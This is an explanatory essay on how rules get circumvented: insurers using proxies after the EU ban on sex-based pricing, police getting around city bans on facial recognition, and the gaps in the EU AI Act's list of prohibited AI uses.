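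Insurers could also use factors correlated with sex, provided these were "true risk factors in their own right". The Commission's example was engine size, which is lawful in motor insurance even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. Motor insurers may not use a driver's height or weight, presumably because it matters to them only as a clue to the driver's sex. The law firm Pinsent Masons made the same point with shoe size, but warned that charging builders more, even if they crashed more often, could be unlawful indirect discrimination because most builders are men. Much of the later argument has been about occupation, which is neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful.

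### How a proxy restores the banned price

Suppose men cost a motor insurer an average of €600 a year in claims and women cost €400. The insurer may not set prices by sex, but it knows that 95% of its builders and 10% of its nurses are men. Builders therefore cost it an average of 95% × €600 + 5% × €400 = €590, and nurses cost 10% × €600 + 90% × €400 = €420. If it prices by occupation, it charges builders €170 more than nurses, which is close to the banned €200 gap between men and women. The table assumes 100 builders and 100 nurses.

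| Driver | Cost, and price by sex | Price by occupation | One price for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male builder | €600 | €590 | €505 |
| Female builder | €400 | €590 | €505 |
| Male nurse | €600 | €420 | €505 |
| Female nurse | €400 | €420 | €505 |

Across all 200 drivers, men pay about €145 more than women, so the proxy restores nearly three-quarters of the gap. The five female builders lose most, paying €190 more than before the ban. An insurer could get a similar result through advertising, without any proxy in its formula. If its adverts attract customers who are 90% women, it can charge every customer €420.

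A regulator could forbid pricing by occupation or shoe size, but banning individual inputs works poorly when a model has hundreds of them. Suppose ten facts about a customer are each 30% more common among men than among women. If the facts are independent and half of all customers are men, a customer for whom all ten are true has a 93% probability of being a man, and a model that had never received anyone's sex would charge that customer about €586. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training adjusts the weight on each input until the predicted claims match past claims as closely as possible, and each of the ten facts reduces the error a little.

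This is why it isn't enough to delete the column that records sex. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) sets out the difference between two kinds of price. With *x* for everything the insurer may use, an insurer that simply ignores sex charges

*share of men among people with x × cost of a man with x + share of women among people with x × cost of a woman with x*

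The shares depend on *x*, so the formula contains a guess at the customer's sex. A "discrimination-free" price uses the same costs but gives everybody the same shares, for example those of the whole customer base:

*share of men among all customers × cost of a man with x + share of women among all customers × cost of a woman with x*

Suppose builders also drive more than nurses, which adds €50 to the cost of insuring a builder of either sex. An insurer that ignores sex then charges builders €640 and nurses €420. The discrimination-free prices are €555 and €505, which differ by the €50 that the extra driving adds.

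### What happened to premiums

Before the ruling, the economics consultancy Oxera forecast in a study for British insurers that a ban would raise young women's motor premiums by up to 25%. After the ban, premiums rose by about 12% for women aged 17 to 22 and hardly moved for men of that age, according to an index from the motoring organisation AA cited in Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*. So the gap between young men and young women shrank at first. Premiums were falling across the market at the time for other reasons, which may explain some of the difference between the forecast and the result.

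Stephen McDonald of Newcastle Business School looked for proxies directly, in a field experiment on the British motor market. He compared price changes across different kinds of driver, which cancels out any general rise or fall in premiums. The Adam Smith Institute's *Markets get around silly regulations* quotes the main findings. Insurers had stopped using sex itself, but for 21-year-olds, insurance became relatively cheaper in occupations with more women and more expensive in those with more men. McDonald found no such shift among older drivers, and no sign that insurers used the type of car as a proxy. The institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed this as proof that insurers had found proxies to undo most of the ban's damage to efficiency. The findings support a smaller claim, since the shift appeared in only one age group and McDonald called them only "some evidence".

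The rating agency Fitch disagreed about occupation. It pointed to a 2011 survey in which insurers quoted lower premiums to pilots of harbour ships, mostly men, than to nurses, mostly women. Owners of mobile discos had the highest premiums, probably because they drive late at night. Fitch was right that a person's job can indicate something about their driving. But the survey was done before the ban, when insurers could use sex itself and did not need a proxy, so it is weak evidence of what they did afterwards.

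Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, studied about 36,000 policies that a German motor insurer had in force in 2011. They reconstructed the insurer's pricing formula from its prices, then recalculated each premium twice, first by leaving out sex and then with a method that the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed in 2011, which is close to the discrimination-free price. They did not compare prices before and after the ban.

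Men aged 21 to 25 had been paying €129 more than comparable women, while women aged 71 to 75 paid €37 more than comparable men. Men and women aged 26 to 65 paid about the same. The two ways of removing sex from the formula gave nearly identical premiums in middle age but different ones for the young and the old. The difference was largest for young women, who would pay noticeably less under the formula that omits sex than under the neutral one, because proxies for sex would preserve part of their old discount.

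The size of the effect depends on how closely the permitted factors correlate with sex. With a single proxy, the share of the gap that remains is roughly the square of the proxy's correlation with sex. The highest correlation in the German data was 0.31, for engine power among drivers aged 21 to 25, which would preserve only about a tenth of the gap. Several weak proxies together preserve more, and Aseervatham and colleagues showed that an insurer could strengthen the effect just by letting the weight on each factor vary with age.

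They also found that leaving sex out hardly reduced the formula's accuracy, and saw this as a further sign that other factors had taken over its role. A simpler explanation is that sex already had little influence on most premiums, because fewer than one in twenty of these policyholders were under 26.

British men still pay more than women for car insurance. In 2012, shortly before the ban, men paid an average of £536 a year and women £425, according to Insurance Times' *"Carmageddon" yet to emerge ahead of EU Gender Directive*. Britain has since left the EU but kept the ban in its Equality Act. In September 2026 the comparison site Confused.com put the averages at £764 and £628, in *Has car insurance gone up?* (2026). The gap has grown from £111 to £136 but fallen from 26% to 22% of the average woman's premium. The figures come from different price surveys, so the change may not mean much.

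These averages cannot show whether insurers use proxies for sex, because men also drive further, choose more expensive cars and have more serious convictions, all of which an insurer is allowed to use. *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, by the consumer group Which?, gives average quotes by drivers' titles for early 2025. Drivers who chose "Mr" received quotes averaging £1,695, against £1,331 for "Miss" and £720 for "Ms". Since "Miss" and "Ms" are both women, most of the gap between them must come from something other than sex, such as age. Among 50-year-olds, drivers who chose "Miss" received higher average quotes than those who chose "Mr".

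The ban may also have raised the average price. Aseervatham and colleagues cite Oxera's finding that unisex motor premiums in Belgium and the Netherlands were higher than the average of separate prices for men and women would have been. One possible reason is that insurers add a margin when they don't know how their mix of customers will change.

### Pricing the driving itself

A telematics policy uses a device in the car or a phone app to record how someone drives, including speed and braking. Insurers can also use this record as a substitute for the driver's sex, and it may be a better signal.

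Suppose every careful driver costs €300 a year and every reckless one costs €1,500. A quarter of men and one in twelve women are reckless. Men then cost €600 on average and women €400, as before. An insurer that prices by sex overcharges the careful man by €300 and undercharges the reckless woman by €1,100. An insurer that prices by driving charges both what they cost. It no longer gains anything by knowing a customer's sex, so it has no reason to look for proxies.

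Men would still pay €200 more than women on average, the same gap as before the ban. But careful men would no longer pay for the recklessness of others, which they did when insurers priced by sex and which was the complaint against that practice. The gap in average premiums is therefore a poor measure of whether the ban worked.

Real devices measure risk imperfectly, and a nurse on night shifts cannot choose to drive at safer hours. Drivers also have to let an insurer monitor them, which some will find worse than a question about their sex. Confused.com credits telematics with part of the recent fall in young drivers' premiums, which dropped by 13% in a year to £1,755 for 17-year-olds. It also credits fewer claims and safer cars, and it makes money by selling policies, so this is weak evidence that telematics lowered premiums. Devices were getting cheaper anyway, so it is hard to say how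 much the ban helped spread them.

### Proxy discrimination and its remedies

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) argues that this problem will grow as models improve. It defines proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact in which a neutral-looking practice is useful to the firm at least partly *because* it harms the protected group. In its example, a life insurer's AI charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have the variants in their families. It is a proxy for genetic information, since it would probably stop predicting claims if the model knew each person's genes. Although most of the customers charged more are Black, membership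 is not a proxy for race, because it would still predict claims in a model that knew each person's race.

Redlining, the refusal of financial firms to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods, was deliberate, but an insurer that tells an AI to minimise future claims can discriminate without intending to. It may never learn why a particular Facebook group helps predict them. Prince and Schwarcz call such unintended discrimination "virtually inevitable" whenever the law forbids using a trait that predicts the outcome and no permitted data capture the same information more directly. If a regulator forbids the obvious proxies for that trait, the AI will find less obvious ones.

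Their reasoning about whether proxies arise is sound, but it doesn't address how much they matter. In the German data, proxies mattered little for most drivers. But that formula used a modest set of conventional factors, and a model with data on people's shopping or browsing could infer their sex far more accurately. Telematics also fits the argument because it supplies the missing direct information, and one remedy the two lawyers consider is requiring firms to use more data.

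Another remedy is to control for the banned trait, as the discrimination-free price does. The insurer has to know each customer's sex to calculate it, which Aseervatham and colleagues call ironic. EU law allows insurers to keep that information, but many British motor insurers have deleted it from the data they train their models on, according to Burning Cost (2026), a blog for pricing specialists. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) offers a method for insurers with restricted access to such data. A harder problem is that the discrimination-free price predicts claims less accurately than a price that lets other variables stand in for sex. An insurer that adopts it alone will overcharge some low-risk customers and lose them to competitors, so a regulator would have to impose it on all insurers.

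A government can also limit insurers to an approved list of factors. Prince (2020), in slides for American insurance legislators, uses the Affordable Care Act as the example. Under that law, health insurers may vary individual premiums only by age, tobacco use, location and family size. A short list gives a pricing model few factors to combine into a proxy for an excluded trait, but an approved factor can itself be a proxy, as location often is for race. The list also prevents insurers from using accurate information, so careful drivers pay more to cover reckless ones. Such a list would have kept telematics out of motor insurance until a regulator approved its use.

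A regulator can instead leave the inputs alone and test the prices. Colorado and New York now require insurers to show that their pricing does not discriminate. The usual test for proxies fits a formula to an insurer's prices twice, once with the protected trait and once without. If the weight on another factor shifts when the trait is added, that factor was standing in for the trait. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied this test to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, and it flagged none of them. But the test treats the two fits as independent, although both use the same prices, and so overstates the uncertainty. When Huang and Hooker corrected this error, they found a statistically significant shift at all 34 insurers, and at 16 the shift was large enough to count as a violation. At every insurer, prices were higher in areas with many minority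 residents than in white areas of comparable risk, by between $34 and $158 a year. Huang and Hooker had only data by postal area and an estimate of race, so they present the result as an illustration of the test, not as a finding against any insurer.

The difficulty with testing is deciding what counts as a fair result. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives an example in which the permitted facts explain all the risk and the protected trait adds nothing, and shows that a non-discriminatory price still fails the three most popular tests of fairness between groups. Pricing by driving alone would fail the simplest of them, which requires the same range of prices for men and women. Huang and Hooker's comparison avoids this problem by allowing for differences in risk, but somebody has to decide which factors are legitimate measures of risk. If occupation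 is on that list, an insurer that charges a female builder €590 will pass the test.

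## City bans on police use of facial recognition

A police department that may not use facial recognition can get around the ban by asking someone the ban does not cover to run the search. This is easier than getting around a ban on pricing insurance by sex, because an insurer has to find other information that reveals much the same thing.

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a collection of photographs and lists the closest matches. American police mostly use it after a crime to identify someone on camera. Live facial recognition scans people as they walk past a camera and alerts the operator when a face matches a watch list. The EU restricts police use of live scanning, but the United States has no federal law on either practice. At least a dozen states limit the technology, according to Marketplace (2025), a public radio business programme. The best-known outright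 bans are city ordinances.

### What the bans cover

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first city to ban its departments from using facial recognition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019). The city's Administrative Code forbids any department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or information that comes from it. The ban does not cover federal agencies, companies or private citizens, according to the trade site Smart Cities Dive. It also exempts federally regulated parts of the airport and port. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt themselves by certifying in writing that they need a technology for an investigation or prosecution. This test is not demanding, because they can either explain how the law would obstruct their work or declare that explaining would obstruct it.

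A department may keep a phone or program with facial recognition built in if it had another reason to buy the product, cannot delete the feature and does not use it. It may also receive a match it did not ask for if it records this in an annual report. The Massachusetts lie detector law has a similar gap for results an employer did not request.

San Francisco bans facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, this might not cover a search on another force's computer or an officer's own phone. But the rule on unrequested matches would be pointless if officers could freely request matches, and the police department tells its staff that results from outside bodies are also off limits.

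Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 with two ordinances. The first stops city bureaus from using facial recognition or directing outsiders to use it for them, according to the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that campaigns for limits on government power. The second, the City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, bars private businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. It exempts unlocking one's own phone, face detection in social media apps and uses required by other laws. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater.

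The Tenth Amendment Center thinks this second ordinance interferes with private property, and would rather ban companies from sharing facial recognition data with government. That would keep private systems from being used for police work, but it wouldn't help customers who object to a shop scanning their faces for its own purposes.

### Asking another police force to search

The law requires San Francisco police to report when they ask other agencies to run facial recognition searches. In a letter to the city's legislators, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) listed four such requests by two officers. In May 2020 one officer twice sent photos of violent crimes to a fusion centre, an office where state and local forces share information. In June 2021 the other officer sent images of a stabbing suspect to a fusion centre and then to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the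 searches produced a match. An officer later recognised the stabbing suspect from an ordinary alert, and prosecutors charged the suspect.

These requests broke the ban, and both the department's internal affairs division and the city's police accountability agency opened investigations. Lack of training explains only some of the requests. The department held its first training on the law in September 2020, 14 months after the ban took effect and after the first officer had already broken it. But the second officer's requests came almost five months after every member of the force was notified by bulletin that such searches were unlawful.

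According to the trade news site Biometric Update, the police had admitted to six breaches by 2024, and the advocacy group Secure Justice sued, alleging many more. The Marshall Project (2025), a criminal-justice news organisation, reports that police in Austin, Texas, have also asked other forces to run searches. The true number of requests is unknown because a suspect has no way to know that one officer emailed a photo to another.

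In New Orleans this practice came before the ban and helped to cause it. The police had denied for years that they used facial recognition. In late 2020 the local news site The Lens revealed that detectives were sending photos to the state police and the FBI. The denial was accurate only in that the department did not own the software. A month later the city council voted 6–1 for a ban, which The Lens reported in *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. The ban covered information from facial recognition as well as the software. The city could still use evidence that others had produced with facial recognition, but only if no city official had asked for it or known that someone was producing it. This was stricter than San Francisco's rule, which lets a department use an unrequested match if it logs the match.

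### A private network that does the searching

The next supplier in New Orleans, Project NOLA, did not need to wait for a request. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the nonprofit in 2009. It collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on the property of businesses and residents who pay an annual fee, according to *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), an NPR report published by Michigan Public. Since 2022, about 200 of the cameras have also scanned faces for roughly 250 people on a watch list. Some are wanted by the police or other agencies, and Lagarde chose others because they appear to be involved in serious crime. When a camera spotted someone on the list, an app alerted officers.

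By then the council had replaced its ban with a looser law that let police use facial recognition in some investigations but not for live alerts. The alerts therefore seem to have broken that law as well. Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, paused them in April 2025 while she checked whether they were legal, shortly before *The Washington Post* published an investigation. She supports a live system run by the city, and told NPR that "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise".

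Lagarde said the network still sends the police "unsolicited" tips because it keeps track of whom they are looking for. Such a tip would be lawful in San Francisco if the police recorded it. Its legality would have been doubtful under New Orleans's 2020 wording, since the police know that the network is producing the tips.

The pause may also have been incomplete. In the ACLU article *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Stanley (2026) describes emails that the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through public records requests. They show officers still sending photos to Lagarde in November 2025 so his system could find suspects. Biometric Update reports that police regained remote access to the network's video that month, but live face alerts stayed off. Stanley presumes that the searches have continued since then, but the only evidence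 that they continued into 2026 is that nobody has shown they stopped.

Wollenweber filed a complaint against the officers, but the department dismissed it, saying their requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. San Francisco investigated two officers for similar requests. Its ban leaves less room for this argument because it also forbids a department to "obtain" a result.

A private supplier is also exempt from some rules that bind the police. Stanley notes that Project NOLA is not subject to open-records laws and has no contract with the department. Wollenweber told Stanley that staff had added people to the watch list after finding them among an arrested person's social media contacts. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by NPR, worries that the arrangement lets the police avoid the warrant they might need to follow someone continuously themselves.

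Lagarde replies that he requires a case number for each police request, and that the people who host his cameras can unplug them at any time. This gives the hosts control but does nothing for the people walking past. Portland's ordinance would probably have stopped a bar from running such a camera indoors. It is less clear whether it would have stopped one above the door, because the ordinance covers places that offer services to the public, and a pavement may not be one.

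### Following clothes instead of faces

Veritone's Track searches video for people by body size, gender, hair, shoes, clothing and accessories, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Marketplace reports that some law enforcement agencies turned to Track because state laws limit facial recognition. The ACLU said Track was the first such tool it had seen in wide use in the United States, and that it raised many of the same privacy concerns as facial recognition.

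Track does not identify people by their faces, so bans that define the technology that way do not cover it. San Francisco's ban, for example, applies to software that identifies people "based on an individual's face". Track would still count as surveillance technology there, which needs a policy approved by the city's legislators. But since voters passed Proposition E in 2024, the police may use a new technology for a year before they submit a policy, and then continue unless the legislators reject it.

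New Orleans had already closed this gap in 2020 by banning software that tracks people by traits such as size, age, speed and clothing. The council knew about such software because the city had used a program called BriefCam for years to search thousands of hours of footage for people who fitted a description. The ordinance names BriefCam. The council kept this part of the ban even when it allowed facial recognition again.

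The two cities therefore treat the same substitutes differently:

| What happens instead of a police search | San Francisco | New Orleans, 2020 ban |
|---|---|---|
| Another force searches at the police's request | Banned | Banned |
| An outsider sends a match nobody asked for | Allowed if logged | Allowed only if the city did not know of the search |
| Police use software that tracks clothing and build | Outside the face ban, but needs a policy | Banned |
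| A business scans faces for itself | Allowed | Allowed |

### Why New Orleans and Virginia gave up their bans

Virginia's ban on facial recognition by local police lasted a year. Reuters (2022) reported that the state would end it in July 2022, and attributed the wider retreat from such bans to rising crime and lobbying by the companies that make the software.

New Orleans followed the same month, when its council voted 4–2 to let the police use facial recognition again. Killings there had reached levels last seen in the mid-2000s, with 145 in the first half of the year, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Shaun Ferguson, then the police superintendent, had argued that the police needed technology to solve these crimes. Lesli Harris, a council member who voted no, said the police had brought no data showing that facial recognition worked, according to the local station WWL-TV.

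Harris had a good point. Reuters reported that killings had risen 67% over two years compared with the previous two, but some of that rise came before the ban took effect at the end of 2020. Violent crime was also rising in cities without a ban, so the ban cannot have caused much of that shared increase. The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022), which welcomed the reversal, also described a surge across cities.

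When killings rise, a ban on police use of facial recognition is easy to argue against, because the police can point to an unsolved murder, while the people the ban protects cannot point to a wrongful arrest that never happened. The federal polygraph ban has faced less of this pressure, partly because Congress exempted government from it. A city's facial recognition ban binds its own police, whom the council also relies on for advice about fighting crime.

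### Conditions instead of a ban

The 2022 rules in New Orleans are a form of risk tiering. They limit facial recognition to 39 listed crimes, including murder, rape and stalking. According to Biometric Update, they also require quarterly reports to the council, a second person's review of each search, and evidence beyond a match before any arrest. Harris and her colleague J.P. Morrell wanted to require a judge's approval and regular reports on whether the technology worked as well, but the council passed the ordinance without their amendment.

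The rule against arrest on a match alone matters even if the software is very accurate. In an invented example, cameras scan 50,000 faces a day, and ten of them belong to people on a watch list. The software recognises nine of the ten and wrongly matches one in 5,000 of the other faces. It sends nine correct alerts and ten wrong ones, so more than half of the people it flags are not on the list. If a careful reviewer rejects eight of the ten wrong matches and keeps all the right ones, nine of the remaining 11 are correct. Polygraph screening was unfair to honest applicants because of the same problem.

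Searches after a crime can also fail because the culprit's photo is not in the database, in which case every match the software suggests is wrong. An officer might try to confirm a match by showing the photo to a witness, but the person in it already resembles the culprit, so the witness may make the same mistake. Extra evidence protects people from a false match only if it does not depend on their appearance, as with a phone record or a fingerprint.

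None of these conditions helped the people the live alerts flagged. Officers got the alerts directly, without a second reviewer or a report to the council. Project NOLA's matches played a role in dozens of arrests, according to Stanley, and the people arrested did not learn that facial recognition was involved. The conditions failed for much the same reason as San Francisco's ban. An officer who gets a match from outside the department can leave it out of the official record. A city that chooses conditions instead of a ban still has to find out what matches its officers get from others.

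### Crimes solved and people wrongly arrested

Police have several times arrested and detained innocent people after false matches, according to Marketplace. When Portland passed its ban, its council cited tests showing that the error rates of commercial software differed by race and gender. The Lens reported that the technology misidentified Black, brown and Indigenous people far more often than white people.

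In the 2020 debate, Ferguson answered that witnesses also pick out the wrong person from newspaper photos. That is true, and it is a reason to treat a match as only a tip. Marvin Arnold, an organiser with the group that drafted the original New Orleans ordinance, thought the software's bias came from deeper inequalities and that a year of technical work would not remove it.

The case for a ban based on errors will weaken if the software improves, and Portland's ordinance acknowledges that it has been improving. The case based on tracking will get stronger, because live facial recognition that never made a mistake would prevent wrongful accusations but would also be a much better tool for following protesters or immigrants. A council that bans the technology only because it is inaccurate may have to reconsider once error rates fall.

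Supporters can point to some successes. Ten inmates escaped from a New Orleans jail in May 2025. The Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local group, reports that Project NOLA's system found two of them in the French Quarter within minutes of the alert, and that officers soon caught both. The group and Kirkpatrick also cite the attack on Bourbon Street that January, when the network's footage helped officers trace the driver's movements and confirm that he had acted alone. But officers were relying on cameras, which no city has banned, so the case is not evidence that scanning faces helped.

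Supporters also credit the network with a sharp drop in crime in New Orleans. The libertarian magazine Reason notes that crime has fallen since 2022 in most major American cities, nearly all of which have no live facial recognition. Crediting the network repeats the mistake of blaming the ban for the rise in killings. A fair test would compare the share of crimes solved in New Orleans and in similar cities, before and after the network began scanning faces. The quarterly reports that the 2022 rules require might have provided some of these figures, but they left out the network's alerts.

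In 2001 the police in Tampa, Florida, trialled live facial recognition in a busy neighbourhood. The ACLU obtained the logs, which showed many errors and not one correct match to a person in the police database. The software is much better now, so the trial is weak evidence of its accuracy today, but it does show how useful it is for police to log every alert.

### Where political support stands in late 2026

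San Francisco's ban is still in force, but the law around it is getting weaker. Proposition E exempted police drones and public cameras from the city's wider surveillance rules. In July 2026 the city's legislators were due to consider a bill to audit compliance with those rules every five years instead of every year, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The previous year's audit had criticised the ability of law enforcement agencies to claim exemptions. Residents who win a case can now recover their lawyers' fees, but another pending bill would make it costlier to sue. The digital rights group EFF says that bill would leave agencies with no financial consequences for breaking the law. This would matter because breaches are already hard to discover.

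Political support can also shift towards restriction. In New Orleans, Kirkpatrick asked the council in 2025 to loosen the rules on live alerts, but the council put off a decision that September, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). By then crime had fallen and federal immigration enforcement had increased. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that the idea of a city-run system had stalled because people feared that state or federal agencies would take control of it. The council never endorsed Project NOLA but did not stop the police from taking tips from it, and Whittington thinks the city has "defaulted to a private model".

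Fear for immigrants has also revived the issue in New York City, where new bills would restrict face and voice scans at businesses and residences (Guerrero, 2026, *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*).

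## The EU's list of prohibited AI uses

A city's ban on facial recognition binds only that city's agencies, so the San Francisco police were able to send their photos to another force. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists the AI uses that the EU prohibits, is harder to avoid in this way. It applies in all 27 member states, and it bans putting a prohibited system on the market or into service as well as using one. But its drafters defined most of the uses narrowly, so a firm can sometimes escape a ban by changing its system slightly.

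The list had eight entries when it took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain how it interprets them. That interpretation is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means.

| Banned practice | Main limit or exemption |
|---|---|
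| Manipulating or deceiving people | Only if it distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | The same |
| Social scoring, meaning rating people on their behaviour or personality | Only if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
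| Building facial recognition databases by mass scraping of the internet or CCTV | Collecting images of particular people is allowed |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety reasons |
| Sorting people by their bodies or faces to infer race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality | Labelling or filtering datasets that someone acquired lawfully |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Certain victims, suspects and threats |

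The whole Act also leaves out national security, defence, research and people's private, non-professional activity.

A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €7 billion. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of at most €140,000.

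The Commission blocks some ways around the bans and leaves others open. A firm that scrapes faces one group at a time still breaks the law if it ends up with the same database as one that scraped them all at once. But the ban on software that guesses a person's religion from their face does not cover guessing it from a headscarf or cross, because sorting people by clothes or accessories does not count as sorting them by their bodies. American police departments used the same gap when they turned to software that tracks clothing.

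### Reading emotions at work and in education

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did not include the workplace emotion ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The final text forbids AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, without specifying how. The Commission reads the ban as limited to biometric data, for consistency with the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system", which contains that limit.

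Biometric data here means data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice, gait, heartbeat or brain activity. It includes the rhythm of someone's typing, but not the meaning of what they type. An employer may therefore use software that judges mood from the words in staff emails, but not from how hard or fast staff type them.

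The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly to include happiness, anger, shame and amusement, but not pain or tiredness, which the Act treats as physical states. Employers may use AI to detect expressions but not to infer emotions from them. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but a shop may not use AI to infer that a shop assistant is unhappy because they aren't smiling.

"Workplace" covers home working, volunteers and job applicants, and "education" covers admissions tests and vocational courses. The ban applies to a language app that reads its users' emotions if their college makes them use it, but not if they choose it for themselves.

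The medical and safety exemption is narrow. It would cover a system that helps an autistic employee read colleagues' emotions. A therapeutic system has to be a certified medical device, and software that looks for burnout or depression among staff remains illegal. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer may monitor the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals but can't cite theft or fraud as a reason for monitoring. The employer may not reuse the data to judge the person's performance.

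### A call centre that scores voices for anger

The EU bans call centres from using software that listens to every call, scores the agent's voice for anger and shows the result to a supervisor who sets bonuses. The Commission gives a nearly identical example. The ban applies even if the agent consents or the scores are proven accurate.

| Change | Does the ban still apply? |
|---|---|
| Call the score "attitude" | Yes, because an angry attitude counts as an emotion |
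| Say that the aim is to reduce staff stress | Yes, because general stress monitoring is not a medical or safety reason |
| Report only how loudly the agent spoke | No, unless the employer uses loudness to infer anger |
| Use the scores only to train the agent | No, if personnel managers never see them and they cannot affect the agent's job |
| Score only the customer's voice | No |
| Score a written transcript of what the agent said | No |

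The transcript is the most useful of these to an employer that wants to keep its existing monitoring system. It can keep the supervisor, the dashboard and the bonus scheme, but the agent now loses points for dismissing a customer with "as I already told you" instead of for a sharp tone. The tool would probably still be high-risk, since it evaluates workers, but the employer could lawfully use it only if the software discards the sound before it scores the call. The American polygraph rules draw a similar line between recordings and transcripts.

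Scoring the customers is a less obvious substitute. The Commission allows it because it can help staff cope with angry callers. But if one agent's customers regularly end their calls angrier than another's, the manager has a proxy for how the first agent behaves. An agent who handles refused refunds will look worse than one who takes orders, so this proxy is poor and could be less fair than the banned score.

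The training exemption is the least secure of the lawful options because Article 5 does not contain it. The Commission inferred it, and a court could disagree.

Other laws limit some of these substitutes. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken EU data protection law by using AI to analyse emotion in the voices of customers and staff, and told the bank to stop. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the authority's reasoning about workers' weak position was much like the reasoning that later justified the ban. The decision also protected customers, which Article 5 would not have done. Member states may also pass laws that protect workers better than the Act does, so a national parliament could close the transcript gap on its own.

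The Future of Privacy Forum also lists points that remain unclear. It is uncertain whether the ban covers a meeting transcription tool that infers emotions as a side feature. The Act's general definition of emotion recognition includes intentions as well as emotions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions too. This could matter a great deal for software that watches applicants' faces for signs of lying, since an intention to deceive is not obviously an emotion.

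The definition of biometric data is also uncertain. EU data protection law uses the term only for data that can identify a person, and under a recital (an explanatory clause) in the AI Act, the Act's own definition should be interpreted in light of the data protection one. If the Court of Justice applied this strictly, the ban could exclude software that detects anger in a voice but cannot identify the speaker.

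### If the science is weak, why ban it only here?

The Act's recitals express "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition. People show emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person shows them differently from day to day. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, similarly concludes from research on faces that facial movements sometimes accompany particular emotions, but not reliably enough to diagnose an emotion without knowing the context.

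*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects that the Act concedes all this but still uses "emotion recognition" as a legal category, as if such systems existed. It proposes "biometric pattern classification" instead. A ban can use the misleading name, though, because it has to describe what vendors sell. For the same reason, Massachusetts law covers tools that merely *purport* to detect lies.

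The scope of the ban is harder to defend. If software cannot read emotions, it cannot read them in shops, advertising or police interviews either, yet the Act mostly allows it there as a high-risk use. The EU's data protection authorities wanted a general ban with exceptions for uses such as health and research. The drafters chose workplaces and schools because of the imbalance of power there, and a worker can't walk away from a camera as easily as a shopper can. But by the same argument, the ban should also have covered police lie detectors, because a suspect has even less power than a worker.

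An employer who infers emotions from transcripts instead of voices may be swapping one weak signal for another. Horiuchi cites a study in which two of OpenAI's older models estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own descriptions. If both are normally distributed, about 59% of the people whom such a model places in the top half for a trait belong there by their own account, compared with 50% by chance. This is only weak evidence about transcripts, because personality is not emotion and newer models may do better.

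Horiuchi argues that a rule tied to the source of the data encourages people to get around it. An applicant whom software labels emotionally unstable faces the same decision-maker whether the label came from a headset or from old posts. Horiuchi proposes covering every such label and adding duties as the evidence gets weaker, the method more intrusive or the decision more serious. But Horiuchi accepts that a source-based line is easier to administer. An employer knows whether it analyses voices, but would have to think hard about whether an email assistant that flags a "frustrated" colleague infers a mental state.

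### Live facial recognition by police

The ban on live facial recognition has the most exemptions. Police may scan a public place to find missing people or victims of certain serious crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve the use in advance. The force must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and report each use.

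The French law professor Ho-Dac (2024) argues in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, an early reading of the Act, that exceptions narrow the prohibitions so much that firms and citizens can't easily predict what is banned. Ho-Dac adds that member states insisted on a strong exception for their police.

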